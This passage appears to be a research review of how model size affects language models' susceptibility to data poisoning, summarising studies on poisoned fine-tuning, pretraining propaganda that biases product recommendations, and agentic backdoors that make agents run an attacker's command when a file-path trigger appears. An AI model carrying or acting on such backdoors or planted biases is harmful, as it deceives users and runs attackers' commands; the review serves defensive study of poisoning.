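The researchers scored each model's responses from 0 to 1 for the unwanted behaviour, and subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning to get a learned score. They regressed the learned score on the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a separate baseline for each series and each poisoning rate. The table shows the results after five passes over the data. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

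| Poison | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value | Extra learned score for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political slant | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour from the first two datasets. The estimated effect of model size is also positive for the backdoor, but this could be due to chance. The differences are moderate. The learned score for harmful answers rises by about 0.24 across the whole range tested, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

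Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend for harmful answers and political slant, with larger versions learning less. The trend remained after a correction for singling out the series because it looked unusual. Bowen and colleagues point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the trend may come from an unusually vulnerable small model rather than from any unusual resistance in the large ones. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant from the second pass onwards, but dropping a series after seeing its results weakens this evidence.

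The score for harmful answers may also exaggerate the effect of size, because specific and convincing answers score higher. A large model that refuses every request scores near zero before fine-tuning, however capable it is. If fine-tuning removed the refusals of a large and a small model equally, the large one could still score higher because it writes better answers. The score for political slant should depend less on ability, and its trend with model size was weaker.

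### Pretraining on passages that favour one company

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues also held the poisoned share fixed, but during pretraining. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. These passages made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the tokens.

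The bias test compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text preferred the promoted company in 51 to 57 percent of cases. The table shows how many percentage points higher this figure was for poisoned models after pretraining and then after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. The instruction-tuning data contained no poison.

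| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

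When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, the effect on pretrained models was about the same at every size. The effect may have reached a ceiling, since the larger models were already almost as biased at 0.01 percent. At 0.001 percent, the effect nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest.

The lower rates are probably closer to a real attack. Graf and colleagues estimate that poisoned comments could end up in about 0.13 percent of the documents in a large web crawl. If each comment has 50 tokens and each page has 1,000, about 0.007 percent of the tokens would be poisoned.

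The rise at 0.001 percent resembles the trend in fine-tuning, but the number of poisoned tokens also rose with model size. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Comparing models with different poisoned shares but similar numbers of poisoned tokens removes most of this difference.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, effect in points | Larger model, effect in points |
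|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 9.5 | 709 million, 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 18.6 | 709 million, 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the larger model was slightly less biased, so the growing number of poisoned tokens could explain the whole rise at 0.001 percent. But the larger model in each pair also saw about ten times as much clean text. If clean text weakens the poison, the larger model could be more susceptible to it, with the two effects cancelling out. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from one in which only the number of poisoned tokens matters.

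### What remains after clean training

Size made a clearer difference after instruction tuning. With 0.1 percent poison, the smallest model kept 40 percent of its bias, while the 709-million-parameter model kept 4 percent and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14 percent. The scores rest on only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the difference between the two largest models is probably noise. The overall decline in retained bias with size is more convincing, because it also appeared when the researchers wrote the poison in two other formats.

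One explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, so they would learn both the poison and the later clean correction faster. The fall is still surprising because every model had the same instruction tuning, while the largest had 20 times as much pretraining to undo. The tuning data came from general chat and safety examples, so it probably contained little about which car to buy.

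The bias may also have become harder to see rather than disappeared. Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models in the format of the poisoned passages and the tuned models in a chat format. A larger model may learn better that a chat calls for different answers from a web comment, and could still be biased when continuing a web comment. Testing the tuned models in the original format would show whether the bias remains there.

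In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, so both the share and the number of poisoned tokens were fixed. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a request contained a certain kind of file path.

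After all the clean training, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13 percent of requests with the smallest model, 52 percent with the middle one and 93 percent with the largest. If the command were equally likely on every request, those figures would mean about 0.4, 2 and 8 percent per attempt. With a different trigger, the rates over 32 attempts also rose with size, but only from 2 to 4 to 10 percent. The agents almost never ran the command without a trigger.

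These results don't show whether larger models learned the backdoor better in pretraining or kept more of it afterwards. The backdoor hardly worked before instruction tuning, because the models had not yet learned the agent's chat format. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92 percent after instruction tuning and barely changed over two further stages of clean training, at 91 and then 93 percent.

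The kind of behaviour tested is a more likely reason for the two pretraining studies' disagreement than the range of model sizes, which can't fully explain it because both studies tested models between 600 million and 2 billion parameters. Ordinary chat training changes how a model answers all sorts of questions, including which product to recommend, but it gives no examples of the right response to a trigger. The poisoned text also differed. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short passages for each pair of companies, whereas Hu and colleagues used many different documents, which may have taught a more general association.

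The fine-tuning study doesn't directly contradict either of them. Bowen and colleagues measured the harm right after training on the poisoned data and didn't test how much would remain after later clean training. Their smallest model was also larger than the largest one that Graf and colleagues trained.

### Comparing sizes within a model family

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), another fine-tuning study, found no clear effect of model size. It fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained the models to insert a particular name, place, animal or year into poems and stories. After accounting for other features of the attack, the rank correlation between model size and attack success was 0.05, which is not statistically significant.

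That analysis grouped the models into three size classes and combined models from different families. For the poem task, the study also gives each model's average success rate over 16 versions of the attack, so we can compare models of different sizes within a family.

| Family | 2–4 billion parameters | 7–9 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 30.1% | 37.1% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
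| Qwen 3 | 33.7% | 46.5% | – | – |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% | 43.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 | 38.4% | 35.8% | – | – |

In three of the four families, the smallest model was the least susceptible. Gemma 2 was again the exception. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier fine-tuning results, and differences between families may have hidden it in the overall correlation.

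Both studies mostly used LoRA, which trains small added components instead of all the model's parameters. When Sun and colleagues trained all the parameters, the average success rate fell from 43 to 5 percent, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may account for much of the fall. The trend with size might therefore differ under other training methods.

### Faster learning or weaker safeguards?

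Bowen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their trend. Larger models may learn more from each example (sample efficiency), or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. If the loss of safety training explained the whole trend, size should matter only for behaviour that such training discourages. But larger models in most families also learned more readily to put a place name in a poem, which isn't harmful. This result slightly favours sample efficiency.

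Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide some evidence for both explanations in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on computer code with security flaws. They then tested whether the models also gave more harmful responses to unrelated prompts. All the training data was flawed, so the study provides little evidence about small poisoned shares, but every model was trained on the same data.

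This wider harm was correlated with model size (r = 0.67). Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Models that behaved better before fine-tuning also deteriorated more, even after accounting for size. This would be expected if fine-tuning mainly undoes earlier safety training.

The timing suggests that fast learning also contributes. The largest model had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and the wider harm appeared only after that. In the one run where a 70-billion-parameter model showed the wider harm, it had learned 87 percent of the task by step 28. Under a fixed training schedule, a model that learns fast can therefore keep training on bad data long after it has learned the task. If developers stopped training each model once it had learned the task, the difference between sizes might shrink.

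Sample efficiency doesn't by itself favour true or false data. Suppose a larger model learns twice as much from every example. If 900 true statements compete with 100 false ones, the larger model learns as if there were 1,800 and 200, so the ratio stays the same. But when an attacker invents a trigger, no true examples compete with the poisoned ones, so learning more from each example only helps the attacker.

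### Does the same efficiency make up for missing data?

If a larger model needs fewer examples, it should also be able to learn a fact when some mentions of that fact are missing. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained four model designs, each at about 200 million and about 400 million parameters, on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, the larger version scored 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher in every design. For more common facts, the larger version did better in two designs and worse in the other two.

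They fitted the chance of a correct answer, for a fact that appeared x times, with the formula

1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α.

A higher α means a model learns more from each mention. For models based on Llama, α was 0.103 with 208 million parameters and 0.120 with 360 million. By this formula, the larger model needs about 52 mentions of a fact to match the smaller one's accuracy on a fact mentioned 100 times. About 70 percent more parameters can therefore make up for losing nearly half the mentions of such a fact. This is consistent with the earlier result that larger models can learn rarer facts.

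However, the formula predicts that the larger model would lose slightly more accuracy than the smaller one if a fact's mentions fell from 100 to 50. The larger model's accuracy would drop from 49.4 to 45.1 percent, and the smaller model's from 45.3 to 41.3 percent. The larger model would lose less only for facts with more than about 11,000 mentions. These figures come from comparing different facts rather than deleting mentions, so they are only a rough guide to what deletion would do.

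A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why missing data can hurt a larger model either more or less than a small one. Suppose a small model's chance of learning something from m examples is 1 − e^(−m/100), and a larger model learns as if it had seen each example twice.

| What the model has to learn | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A planted rule, from 50 examples | 39% | 63% |
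| A rare fact, from 50 mentions | 39% | 63% |
| The same fact, with half the mentions deleted | 22% | 39% |
| A common fact, from 300 mentions | 95% | 99.8% |
| The same fact, with half the mentions deleted | 78% | 95% |

The larger model is more likely to learn both the planted rule and a fact with half its mentions deleted. Deletion hurts the larger model more than the smaller one when the fact is rare (24 points compared with 17) and less when the fact is common (5 compared with 17). Once a model has nearly learned a fact, extra mentions add little, so losing some does little harm. With the planted rule, learning more from each example helps the attacker, so the larger model does worse for the developer.

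Experiments outside language modelling also suggest that larger models depend more on having plenty of data. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) trained models to find objects in pictures. Training on all the pictures instead of half raised the accuracy score by 0.025 for a large model and 0.007 for a small one, so losing half the pictures would lower the large model's score more. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) also found that larger models of brain scans gained more from extra data.

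The result also depends on how a model uses the data that remain. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), larger models of up to 72 billion parameters reached a lower test loss when trained on the same limited set of mathematics problems, although learning efficiency improved more slowly beyond 32 billion. But heavy repetition again hurt larger models more in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which trained ordinary language models on the same billion tokens 96 times.

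None of these studies trained the same models on both poisoned and deleted data. The nearest comparison is *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025), which continued the pretraining of two models on Portuguese web text. One version of each model trained on all 100 billion tokens. Another made two passes over the 10 billion tokens that a filter had selected as educational, so nine tenths of the text was left out of its training.

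The 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained on the filtered text. The 1.1-billion-parameter model scored about 0.7 points lower overall with the filtered text than with all the text, but 0.7 points higher than with 20 billion unfiltered tokens. The larger model therefore gained more from removing poor text than it lost from having less text, while for the smaller model the two effects nearly balanced. This is only weak evidence about false data, since most of the text that the filter removed was probably not false, just less useful for the tests.
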